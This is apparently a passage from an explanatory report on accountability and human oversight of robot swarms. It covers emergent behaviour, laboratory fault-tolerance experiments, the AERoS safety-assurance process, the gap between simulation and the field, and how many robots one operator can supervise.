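# Governing robot swarms outside the laboratory: accountability and oversight

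## What a robot swarm is and why it is hard to govern

Swarm robotics is the study of how groups of autonomous robots can organise themselves. Each robot in a swarm acts on what its own sensors detect nearby and, in many designs, on short messages from its neighbours. The group's behaviour arises from these local interactions, without a central computer assigning the work. Researchers model swarms on ant colonies, shoals of fish and flocks of starlings. Engineers want to use them for work that spreads over a wide area, such as search and rescue, farming, environmental monitoring and parcel delivery, partly because a group of simple, interchangeable robots can keep working after losing a few members.

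Once robots leave the laboratory, somebody has to answer for what the group does and somebody has to be able to watch and stop it. Both are harder with a swarm than with a single machine. An investigator who takes apart a faulty robot lawnmower can hope to find the fault inside it, but a swarm's fault may lie in how the robots behave as a group, even when each one works as its designers intended.

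Researchers do not agree on how to define a swarm. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) compares thirteen published accounts and proposes six conditions: more than one robot; robots of a similar kind; a group behaviour that an observer can recognise; agency, meaning that each robot senses its surroundings and sets its own control action; local interaction; and no leader or outside control. A flock of starlings meets all six, while a drone light show fails the conditions on agency and outside control. The requirement that the robots be similar is the most contestable, since most of the thirteen accounts omit it. Three features matter most for governance: decentralised control, local sensing, and emergent behaviour, which is a pattern of the whole group that arises from the robots' interactions and that no single robot contains.

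### How a group pattern arises

A small laboratory experiment shows what it means for no robot to contain the pattern. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, had ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots made for teaching, travel together to an infrared beacon. Each e-puck ran the same four rules:

1. If the proximity sensors detect anything within a short radius, turn away from it.
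2. Keep a timer running since the last such turn. If it passes 2.5 seconds, nothing has been close for a while and the robot may be drifting off, so turn towards the side where the signals of other robots come from. (Each robot carries an infrared emitter that flashes 80 times a second, so that the others can tell it from background light.)
3. Register whether light from the beacon reaches the robot. The sensor gives only "on" or "off", with no direction and no distance.
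4. If it is "on", use a slightly larger radius in the first rule.

The first two rules keep the robots together as a loose flock, and the length of the timer sets how dense the flock is. The other two make the flock travel. Robots block one another's light, so only those on the side facing the beacon register "on". These front robots turn away from their neighbours slightly sooner than the rest. Most of their neighbours are behind them, so turning away moves them towards the beacon. The robots behind then have fewer neighbours nearby, their timers run out, and they turn towards the flock's centre, which has shifted forward. The whole flock moves to the beacon this way at about 12 centimetres a minute.

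No e-puck could make this trip to the beacon alone, because none can detect where the beacon is. In the experiments, the behaviour needed at least five robots. One robot's program contains no instruction to go to the beacon, and testing one robot on a bench would never reveal the behaviour. Proof that each robot works correctly is therefore weak evidence about how the group will behave. Engineers have to look for faults and hazards at both the robot level and the swarm level.

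*Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, by Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, describes a variant in which the robots have no sense of direction. Each robot broadcasts its presence and the identities of its neighbours by short-range radio. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost one. If the count is at or below a threshold, typically two or three, the robot turns round. When it regains contact, it sets off in a random direction. A robot that detects a target object raises its threshold to infinity, so it turns back at any lost connection, and the swarm gathers round the object and encloses it. Here too, the code contains no instruction to form the enclosure. Swarm robots also often cannot detect that the job is complete. Robots that sort objects into a heap may, if nobody switches them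 off, scatter the heap and build it again somewhere else, so somebody outside the swarm has to judge when it should stop.

An outside observer cannot tell from movement alone whether a group is a swarm. Vega and Nowzari describe six agents that move around a circle at even spacing. A swarm can produce this motion if each robot has a one-bit sensor and turns one way at full rate when another robot is in view, and the other way when none is. But six ducks on a merry-go-round trace the same paths, and so do six machines on routes planned in advance. Even complete position records would not distinguish these cases, so after an accident investigators need the robots' controllers and internal logs, not just video and tracking data, to establish whether the group was a swarm.

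The pattern may also depend on settings in ways that simulation does not reproduce. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, a 2025 study, transferred several simulated group behaviours to small camera-equipped robots. Most carried over well, but circling was stable over a narrower range of conditions on the real robots than in simulation.

### Emergence, autonomy and scale

The beacon trip is what Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, call a puzzle, because with enough effort someone can find the rules that produce the desired pattern. They call large swarms in the real world a mess. Both terms come from the systems theorist Russell Ackoff. Real-world swarms meet people, animals and other machines. Regulation, monitoring, public trust and cost all depend on one another, and solving any one of them separately does not help much.

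Many governance frameworks for robots and artificial intelligence already exist. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) think that most of these frameworks' methods also apply to swarms, but that three properties of swarms call for an additional layer of governance.

Swarms are built to produce emergent behaviour, which engineers ordinarily treat as a bug and remove. A regulator therefore cannot simply demand that the group do nothing beyond what is built into its individual robots, since that would forbid the swarm's useful behaviour along with its accidents. Swarms are also usually stochastic, so the same robots from the same start may behave differently on the next run. Specialists disagree about how much this matters for certification. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, hold that decentralised behaviour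 resists formal proof. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argued earlier that emergent systems should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex distributed systems, but they conceded that most of the necessary tools did not yet exist, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

The individual robots of a swarm also have unusually high autonomy. Each selects its next action from local information, without an operator's approval. Winfield and colleagues consider human monitoring, and the power to intervene, essential for this reason. But the definition of a swarm requires that there be no outside control, which, taken strictly, leaves no room for an operator. Vega and Nowzari admit that this condition is hard to define precisely, and they model practical systems on a sheepdog with a herd, in which the dog guides the herd but the herd organises itself.

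The remaining property is scale. A swarm may have tens or thousands of robots, or millions in the case of the nanorobots that some researchers propose for cancer treatment, and nobody can follow each of them. Because the robots also influence one another in non-linear ways, Volpe, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap for Animate Matter*, rate the control of many autonomous robots as a particularly hard problem. Scale also affects how a swarm fails. A swarm has no central computer whose failure would stop every robot, but identical robots usually run identical programs, so an error in the program is present in all of them. The literature tends to present only the strength. Winfield and colleagues, for example, say that a swarm has no common-mode failure point, meaning no single cause that makes many units fail at once, because its control is decentralised.

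Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Oversight is the ability of people to see what a system is doing, understand it and intervene in time. For the e-pucks, that would mean noticing that the flock is heading the wrong way, which people cannot tell from any single robot's sensor readings. A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. One could arise if a swarm hurt someone even though its programmer, owner and operator had each taken proper care.

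Meaningful human control is control close enough that an outcome reflects human reasons and investigators can trace it to a person who understood the system. The phrase became common in diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons, although Verbruggen (2019) observes in *The Question of Swarms Control* that even its supporters there do not agree on what it means. A safe state is a condition that a robot can enter without creating a new danger, such as stopping or hovering. In a swarm, this needs to be checked for the group as well as for each robot, because fifty delivery robots that stop at the same doorway will block it, even if one stopped on the pavement would only be a nuisance.

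### From scripted fleets to swarms

Few true swarms are in civil use, and much of the experience with large groups of robots comes from systems that only resemble swarms. It helps to arrange all these systems by where the coordination takes place.

Light-show drones are at the scripted end of the spectrum, because someone writes each drone's flight path beforehand. Vega and Nowzari's notation makes the difference from a swarm precise. Let *p*ᵢ be the position of robot *i*, *ṗ*ᵢ its rate of change, *u*ᵢ the robot's control input and *t* the time. For a scripted drone, *ṗ*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ, *t*), so its motion depends on its own position, its control input and the time. In a self-organising group, *ṗ*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*P*, *u*ᵢ, *t*), where *P* stands for the positions of all the robots, so what one robot does affects what the others do next. Like a swarm, a light show has many machines operating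 close together, and a single cause can make many of them fail. But it has no emergence and almost no autonomy. Accountability should therefore be easier, because someone wrote the script and a crew runs the show.

Fleets that depend on a common server fall in the middle. Zhou and Hunt give the example of warehouses in which a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots. Robotaxis are another example, although each car drives itself and relies on the company's systems for services such as dispatch and remote help. Like swarms, these fleets are large, and each robotaxi also has much of the autonomy of a swarm robot. Group effects such as traffic jams can arise, but they are unwanted. People can monitor and halt the whole fleet from the server, but a server failure can also affect the whole fleet.

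Truly decentralised swarms are at the far end, and Verbruggen distinguishes two kinds. In coordination by consensus, the robots divide tasks among themselves, for example by a vote or an auction. In emergent coordination, each robot responds only to those around it, as the e-pucks do. She also describes two centralised forms, one with a single leader and one with layers of command. Most roboticists would not call these centralised forms swarms, but writers on defence policy do, which explains much of the confusion in news reports. She suggests the term "proto-swarm" for many machines that attack at once without coordinating among themselves.

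A centralised group is easier to plan for, but losing its leader can cripple it. A decentralised group has no single point of failure and keeps working when communications are poor, but it is less predictable. Verbruggen observes that human control is hardest over decentralised swarms made of cheap, simple units, which are also the most novel and militarily attractive.

A system can move along the scale between central control and self-organisation. Zhou and Hunt propose groups that follow a central planner while conditions allow and turn into swarms when they do not. For each region, the planner compares the burden of central control with that of local control, and releases the robots there when central control is more burdensome by a set margin. In their simulations, based on a transport task, the controller moved from an optimal planner to a faster approximate one when the optimal planner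 finished fewer than 80 per cent of its batches in time, and to full self-organisation when the approximate one finished fewer than half. The simulations tested only one trigger, computing load, and involved no physical robots. Switching is harder when communications are jammed, the command channel is hijacked or the operator is lost, because the robots cannot reach or trust the centre and must determine for themselves when to return to central control. During the switch, some robots have changed mode and others have not, and neither the planner's guarantees nor the swarm's coherence holds. An oversight plan that assumes a working link to the centre would fail during such a switch.

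### What is in use in late 2026

In January 2025, Winfield and colleagues knew of no swarm in commercial use. They cited a forecast by the swarm researcher Marco Dorigo and colleagues that swarms would be used in agriculture, inspection, ecological monitoring and military support by 2030, and in cities within ten years.

The Dutch company AgXeed has more than 100 driverless tractors in over 20 countries, most of them in commercial use, with over 120,000 hours of field work behind them, according to Morrison (2026), in *AgXeed raises €20m to prove autonomous farming can pay its way*. That is an average of about five tractors per country, so many of them probably work far from the next one. The tractors are evidence that farmers will buy autonomous machines, but not that those machines coordinate with one another, which is what would make them a swarm.

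There is less evidence for firefighting and inspection. Winfield and colleagues invented their firefighting drone case to work through the risks, and they include inspection as part of the 2030 forecast. Products may have reached fire services or inspection companies since. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) covers outdoor trials in which the robots checked for collisions among themselves, but as of November 2026 it still treats extensive field data as a prerequisite for full-scale deployment.

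The word "swarm" is most common in defence, where its meaning is also least certain. In 2019, Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away. Since then, Sweden has presented a system for use with ground troops, in a video of ten quadcopters relaying pictures from above a snowy forest (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let one operator direct many drones (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*). In September 2026, the US Air Force was still looking for AI-controlled swarms to guard its bases (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*).

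Two recent sources claim that the use of swarms is moving beyond trials. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports a claim by CETC that China is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment, though CETC, as a Chinese state defence company, has reasons to say so. State television showed one such system, Atlas, in March 2026. It includes a command vehicle, which suggests some central direction but doesn't show how the drones coordinate in the air. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), a commentary that urges NATO to follow Ukraine's example, makes the stronger claim that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. If that is right, Verbruggen's forecast was far too cautious. But "swarm" in such reports may mean anything from one operator launching several drones to drones that divide the targets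 among themselves.

A demonstration by the company Auterion on a farm in Maryland shows why the difference matters for accountability. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes five quadcopters that rose in a V formation and faced an old British tank. The operator marked five spots on the tank in the picture from the lead drone and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on to its spot, and hit the tank with chalk instead of explosives. Each drone had considerable autonomy in that last stretch, but a person had chosen all five aim points. If the drones had divided the tank among themselves, no person would have chosen the aim points.

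## What laboratory tests show about the safety of swarms

Anyone accountable for a swarm will want evidence that it is safe, and will most often be told that swarms tolerate failure by nature. Bjerknes and Winfield observe that research papers frequently assert this, usually along with the claim that swarms can grow very large, although few researchers had tested either claim systematically.

Winfield and Nembrini had already raised doubts in 2006, when they analysed how failures of individual robots affect the group. They found that swarms cope much better with robots that fail completely than with robots that fail partly. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) call this result somewhat counter-intuitive in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*. A single robot that keeps running but sends out wrong information can badly disrupt the rest.

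### The robot that cannot move but still signals

Bjerknes and Winfield later tested this on the ten e-pucks that travel to an infrared beacon as a flock. They considered three ways for a robot to fail:

- Everything fails, for instance because the robot loses power. The dead robot becomes an obstacle, and the others drive round it.
- The infrared sensors fail. The robot may then leave the flock and wander about as a moving obstacle. This is unlikely, because an e-puck has eight of these sensors.
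- The motors fail and everything else keeps working. The robot stays where it is, or turns on the spot if only one motor has failed, and its infrared emitter goes on flashing.

A robot with dead motors does by far the most harm, because its neighbours cannot tell it from a healthy one. When the flock moves on, the timers of the robots nearest to the stuck one run out, and the rule that keeps the flock together makes them turn back towards its signal. Bjerknes and Winfield say the stuck robot "anchors" the swarm. The flock gets away only if its drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull, and sometimes a healthy robot stays behind and circles the stuck one.

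Researchers disabled robots on purpose and timed how long the rest of the flock took to leave them behind. They did ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
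| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds; the flock reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A dead robot delayed the flock by about one minute and a stuck one by about nine. That difference is large, although runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds for one stuck robot. With two stuck robots, the flock broke down completely in four of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind in the other six.

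According to Oğuz and colleagues, swarm researchers often detect failures with a time-out. If a robot does not answer a message within a set time, the others treat it as broken. This would catch a complete shutdown, which is fairly harmless, but miss the more harmful case of a robot whose motors have failed while its radio still works. A supervisor whose screen shows only which robots are online would miss the motor failure too. One remedy is for each robot to check its own motors and switch itself off entirely when they fail. Based on the e-puck figures, that would cut the delay from nine minutes to one.

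### How reliability changes with the size of the swarm

Engineers use the name *k*-out-of-*n* for a system that works as long as at least *k* of its *n* parts work. If each robot works with probability *p*, and the robots fail independently of one another, the probability that the group succeeds is

*P* = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *n*, so each term of the sum is the probability that exactly *i* robots work.

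If ten robots are each 90 per cent reliable and any five of them can do a task, the probability that enough of them work is about 0.9999. The swarm looks extremely robust because this calculation assumes that a failed robot does not stop the others. If a single stuck robot can halt the group, all ten have to work, and the probability falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With fifty robots, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

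The e-pucks fell between these extremes. The flock always got away from one stuck robot and sometimes failed to get away from two, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm copes as long as at least nine-tenths of its robots work. For robots that are 90 per cent reliable, the formula then gives:

| Condition for success | 10 robots | 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any five robots work | 0.9999 | almost 1 |
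| At least nine-tenths of the robots work | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Every robot works | 0.35 | 0.005 |

Extra robots make the group safer only if the failed ones do not get in the way of the others.

Reliability also falls with time. Bjerknes and Winfield used an average of eight hours between failures, taken from an earlier two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. If failures come at a constant rate, a robot is still working after *t* minutes with probability e^(−*t*/480). The flock travels about 12 metres in 100 minutes. Even on the generous assumption that any five e-pucks are enough, its reliability is about 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 minutes and 0.29 after eight hours.

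Stuck robots make a swarm less reliable as it grows. The swarm's diameter increases with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it needs to leave a stuck robot behind grows in proportion to the number of robots. Ten e-pucks took 879 seconds, so forty would take about 59 minutes. Each robot has about an 11 per cent chance of failing in that time, which means four or five failures among the forty. The calculation assumes that the swarm can tolerate four, so its reliability is about 50 per cent. Tripling the time between failures to 24 hours would raise the largest swarm that is still 90 per cent reliable from 20 robots to 70.

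The exact numbers deserve little trust, because Bjerknes and Winfield never ran more than ten robots and had to assume a threshold of nine-tenths for larger groups. Their main argument does not need exact numbers, because a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that swarms are by nature robust and able to grow freely. They limit their method to teamwork, in which the robots achieve something together that none could achieve alone. It does not cover parallel work, such as ten robots each weeding a separate row of a field, where one stuck robot may leave only its own row unfinished.

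### Dealing with a faulty robot

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune response, in which the robots themselves detect faulty members and deal with them. The simplest response is to shut the faulty robot down, which ends the anchoring but leaves an obstacle behind. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) shows this in simulations where groups of 5, 10 and 20 wheeled robots fetched items across an arena ten metres square, either open or with three corridors, each two metres wide. Robots that had shut down formed clusters that hindered the others and sometimes blocked the corridors completely. These robots were working in parallel rather than as a team, so parallel work protects a swarm from faulty members less than it seems to.

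O'Keeffe compared this policy with early maintenance, in which a robot returns to base at the first signs of wear, while it can still drive. Early maintenance did as well or better in almost all cases. It also deals with gradual faults, which motors and sensors often develop in use, for example as dirt builds up. Swarm researchers had left these out, and usually make a robot fail suddenly. To detect wear, each robot compares its speed, turning and power use with those of the others and with a store of known faults. Without the store, wear that affected every robot equally would look normal.

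A robot's position signal may drop out intermittently among obstacles, and the robot's errors may spread to its neighbours without any robot reporting a failure. Oğuz and colleagues knew of no earlier swarm method for such intermittent faults. In their method, each robot receives position information from a leader along two separate routes through the swarm. If a statistical test shows that the two versions disagree, the robot relies on the backup route until the fault clears. The method worked in formations of 20 robots, but it needs a stable chain of command and a fault-free leader. Any robot can become the leader, so the swarm does not depend on one particular machine, although the method gives up some decentralisation to make faults detectable.

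### AERoS and the public cloakroom

None of these methods covers how to show that a whole swarm is safe enough for a particular place. Safety assurance does this through planned work that produces evidence and an argument for the safety of a stated use. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out such a process for emergent behaviour. It adapts guidance for machine learning because the existing international standards for service and industrial robots deal with robots one at a time and do not cover hazards that arise only in the group.

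AERoS has six stages, and developers go back to an earlier stage whenever they find a safety problem. Its example is a public cloakroom at events for 50 to 10,000 people, where robots collect, store and return jackets.

Developers first define the scope by describing the place, the robots and the behaviour they want from the group. They also identify hazards, such as robots blocking an important route. To derive safety requirements, they trace how a fault in one robot could affect its neighbours and then grow into a hazard for the whole swarm. At this and every later stage, they add to a written argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence.

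In the second stage they put numbers on the requirements. AERoS groups these under performance, adaptability, human safety and environment, and asks what should hold when everything works, when some robots are faulty and in the worst case. Sorted by robot and swarm level instead, some of the sample requirements are:

| Level | Sample requirement for the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Robot | Weigh less than 3 kg and carry less than 2 kg |
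| Robot | Stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee, and below 0.5 within 2 metres of a trained worker |
| Robot | Move at least every 100 seconds when outside the delivery site |
| Swarm | Have fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 metres per second if there are no faults, and fewer than two if there are |
| Swarm | Have less than 10 per cent of robots standing still outside the delivery site at any time |
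| Swarm | Keep the rise in stationary robots below 10 per cent when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors |
| Swarm | Have fewer than five robots at a time asking a trained worker for help |

The requirement about wheel motors covers partial failure, the kind that held back the e-pucks. The sample list omits robots that send false information and faults that come and go.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had one expert in safety-critical systems review the requirements, then tried them out in Gazebo, a three-dimensional simulator, in a copy of their own four-metre by four-metre laboratory. They left one requirement out of the simulation, that the swarm should work only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them.

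In the third stage, developers decide what will count as evidence, including how closely the tests must match the real site, how often to repeat them and how to divide them among the different faults and surroundings. They also define what to measure. In the cloakroom, for example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. Developers limit the information available to each robot as well. It can hold two gigabytes of data and exchange information with other robots only within five metres. Without such limits, a simulated swarm could pass its tests by using information that real robots would never have.

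Developers design the behaviour only in the fourth stage. They can write rules for a single robot but not for the group, so they propose a set of rules, run many robots with it, measure what the group does and try again. They log their reasons as they go.

In the fifth stage they verify the result against the requirements, using a method suited to each requirement. A mathematical model of a faulty wheel would be very complicated, so AERoS recommends simulation or physical tests for motor faults. For the limit on stationary robots it recommends a probabilistic model, which lists the states a robot can be in and the chances of switching from one to another. A computer can then calculate how likely robots are to stay still for too long.

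The last stage is deployment. Before they install the swarm, developers write down where they expect reality to differ from the tests. They then try the complete system in realistic conditions, in a place where the robots cannot obstruct the emergency services. They must have a way to shut down every robot in an emergency.

In their 2023 work, Abeywickrama and colleagues did not take the cloakroom swarm through all six stages of AERoS or apply the process to another kind of swarm. They left out robots that learn and postponed ethics and regulation to later work. A later proposal for ethical risk assessment addresses part of this postponed work. AERoS therefore specifies which evidence developers should collect, but it does not show that any swarm has passed.

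### Five robots and a fire exit

A follow-up study, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024, which appeared at an IEEE conference in May 2025), collected some of that evidence by checking two requirements for a small version of the cloakroom. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, wandered at random through a room 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to lift and take to a strip along one wall. The first requirement was that no robot ever enter a red zone in one corner, which kept a fire exit clear, and that no more than one robot at a time be in the amber zone around it. The second was AERoS's limit of 10 per cent on stationary robots. One robot in five is 20 per cent, so none could stand still, which shows that percentages written for large swarms can change their meaning in a small test.

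The team compared four descriptions of the same swarm. They ran a simple simulator 1,000 times and a more detailed one, with realistic physics, 10 times. They used the results to build mathematical models of the swarm. They then examined these by model checking, in which a computer searches every state a model can reach for one that breaks a requirement. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots while external cameras recorded the robots' positions. Each run lasted 200 seconds.

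The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at every level of testing. Model checking showed a robot in the red zone at step 11 of 200. A robot was in the red zone at 14 of the 200 steps in the model built from the simple simulator, and at 46 in the model built from the detailed simulator. With real robots, the red zone was occupied for an average of 73 out of 200 seconds. The amber zone held more than one robot for 11 seconds in the detailed simulator and for 44 seconds in the tests with real robots.

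The violation is unsurprising, since the red zone takes up more than a tenth of the floor and the robots were not programmed to avoid it. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon that the robots can detect. The more useful finding is that both simulators correctly predicted a violation but underestimated its extent. The real robots ran the same code as the detailed simulator, so the software does not explain the difference. Chance may explain part of it, since the robots move at random and there were only five physical trials. The team considered it too expensive to run enough trials to find out.

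Model checking does not solve this problem. It covers every path through the model, but the team filled the model with averages from the simulators, so a pass would apply only to the room as simulated.

The physical trials also lasted less than 17 minutes in total, too short to show that the swarm meets the AERoS limit of less than one serious collision a day. If serious collisions occur at random, a developer needs about three days of trials without one to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one a day. Showing that the swarm also meets the limit with faulty robots would take further days for each kind of fault.

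### What changes outside the laboratory

Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between how robots behave in simulation or the laboratory and how they behave in the field. Few swarm researchers have measured it. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* includes a survey of 330 papers from recent robotics and control conferences. Of these, 8 per cent reported an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent reported one with more than three drones. Garzón Ramos and Hauert write that researchers have mostly treated the swarm as a closed system, in which they can isolate whatever affects it, but that in the real world it is an open one.

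The gap can be wider for a swarm than for a single robot, because small errors in each robot affect the interactions that produce the group's behaviour. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same decentralised program in front of audiences on tabletop robots, small drones and human-sized wheeled robots. In one behaviour, all three groups recognisably moved apart and came together again, but a cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12 on the tabletop robots and 26.9 on the drones. The program counted control steps instead of seconds, and the large robots carried out 21 steps a second while the drones managed about 6. A safety rule that counts steps can go wrong in the same way. A monitor that raises an alarm once a robot has stood still for 100 steps will do so after about 5 seconds on the large robots and about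 17 on the drones.

Laboratory tests also rely on conditions that the field does not provide, and each of them supports a different part of the evidence.

The e-pucks and the cloakroom robots drove in indoor arenas, and AERoS restricts the cloakroom to dry, smooth floors with steps of no more than half a centimetre. In mud or on gravel, a robot can get stuck even though its motors and radio work, and it then affects its neighbours in the same way as a robot with dead motors. Rough ground would therefore make the most harmful failure more common, and the rest of the flock might also need longer to pull away. This makes the times that Bjerknes and Winfield measured, and the estimates of swarm size that depend on them, less reliable guides to how a swarm would perform on such ground.

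The best field data are on radio conditions. In the outdoor trials of *Robust Safety Assurance*, each of eight drones calculated twice a second the region it could occupy during the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its position, and broadcast that region. If a drone received a region that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. Every message had arrived without delay in the simulator, but outdoors each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. When operators deliberately ordered the drones to the same point, the drones still detected all 140 impending collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead.

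The researchers' explanation is that a drone needs only one message to get through, and the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. But this assumes that the losses are independent, whereas interference can last for several seconds. Unreliable radio undermines any evidence from simulators with perfect communication. It also shows a weakness in AERoS's sample requirements, which consider a swarm in which a tenth of the robots have lost communication completely, whereas all of the drones could communicate but lost some messages. Radio also limits how large the swarm can grow. By the researchers' calculation, the on-board computers could handle nearly 4,000 drones, but the radio network would fail long before that. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, Hauert (2026) thinks that swarms are close to working outside the laboratory without special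 preparation, but wants them to use global as well as local communication. That could help people to monitor a swarm, but it would also make the swarm depend more on its network.

AERoS specifies dry conditions for all its cloakroom simulations, which is reasonable indoors, but the results don't show how the swarm would perform in rain. The eight drones flew in gusts of wind and with satellite positioning errors, but their six flights as a group covered little of a year's weather. Bad weather most undermines the *k*-out-of-*n* calculation, because the formula assumes that robots fail independently and bad weather affects them all at once. If ten robots are each 90 per cent reliable because a storm grounds them all on one day in ten (a common-mode failure), the chance of success is 0.9, not 0.9999, however many spares there are.

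The cloakroom trials included no attendees, so their collision and fire-exit results apply only to a room without them. The robots' cameras recognised other robots, carriers and walls by printed markers, which attendees do not wear. A robot's distance sensors would register an attendee as an obstacle, but to follow the rule about slowing down near attendees, the robot must know that the obstacle is a person. This is presumably why AERoS requires people to carry locating devices, the one requirement that the team did not simulate. The rule would also affect the swarm's performance, because one attendee in the middle of the test room would be within three metres of every robot. The whole swarm would then have to slow to 0.25 metres per second, although the robots can reach 2.

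People also react to robots in ways that collision tests do not measure. Imran and colleagues surveyed 54 spectators, who rated the drones and the large robots as more hostile than the tabletop robots and felt less comfortable near them. The groups of robots differed in size, sound and staging as well as movement, so the cause is unclear from this study. Whatever the cause, a visitor who steps back from a robot that seems threatening may walk into the path of another.

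Finally, laboratory staff are on hand to replace a battery, remove a broken robot or end a run. O'Keeffe points out that current robots generally cannot repair themselves or each other in the field, and that people may be unable to reach them in the dangerous places for which engineers often propose swarms. His own early-maintenance results depend on a base where somebody services the robots. The outdoor drones also depended on people, because after braking they hovered until they received the all-clear from the ground station, and a drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. Short trials are therefore weak evidence of how a swarm would perform over a working day without staff nearby. If each robot failed every eight hours on average, a swarm of a hundred would have a new failure about every five minutes, and somebody would have to notice it and decide what to do.

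## Whether one person can supervise a hundred robots

The person who deals with those failures will often be working alone, because a company that needs one operator for every robot saves little by using a swarm. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the computer scientist Julie Adams says she expects large-scale parcel delivery to require a single person to be responsible for very large numbers of drones. That person would oversee the drones and bear much of the accountability for them.

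### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. A simple estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to check on it and give it new instructions:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 6 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise 60/6 + 1 = 11 robots. While the first robot works alone, the operator attends to the other ten, then returns to the first just as it needs help again. With a hundred robots, the operator would have about 0.6 seconds for each. For each to get 6 seconds, the robots would have to work alone for almost ten minutes.

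Even 11 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the operator can switch between robots instantly. If it takes 3 seconds to recall what each robot was doing, every visit takes 9 seconds and the limit falls to seven. The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If a gust of wind hits all 11 at once, the last one waits a minute for help. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and flight operations, similarly argues that one person managing a team of aircraft cannot choose a route, resolve a collision, assign an objective and restore a radio link for every aircraft before the situation changes.

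When commands go to groups, the operator divides attention among groups instead of robots. If a group of ten still needs only 6 seconds a minute, one person can manage 11 groups, or 110 robots. If checking a group takes 12 seconds because there is more to look at, one person can manage six groups, or 60 robots. Kolling (2017) plots the operator's effort against the number of robots as three curves. Effort stays flat when one command serves the whole swarm, whatever its size, rises in proportion when each robot needs separate attention, and rises faster than that when the operator must also coordinate the robots with one another.

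The curve stays flat only while no robot needs individual attention. A display that shows ten robots as one symbol can hide a robot whose dead motors are holding back the rest. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that heat maps and similar summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need access to single robots to diagnose faults. At the failure rate that Bjerknes and Winfield used for their e-pucks, a hundred robots produce a new fault about every five minutes. If each fault takes two minutes to sort out, the operator spends about two-fifths of the time on single robots while the others run unwatched.

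Summaries can also hide mistakes that the robots do not detect. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet that explored tunnels in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The designers had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes misreported an object's type or location. The designers then gave the supervisor more ways to step in, and the workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until they improved the interface.

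### The OFFSET exercises

The best field evidence on group commands comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that aimed to let small infantry units use about 250 robots in a city. It held six field exercises, mostly in mock towns where the US Army trains. According to *GURU*, military drones at that time normally needed at least one operator each.

Two teams built complete systems. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one, called RISE, and addresses whether a single operator could use it to command more than 150 vehicles. The evidence about operators is more detailed for the other system, CCAST. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports measurements of CCAST operators' workload during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. All three researchers worked for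 organisations that had helped to build CCAST.

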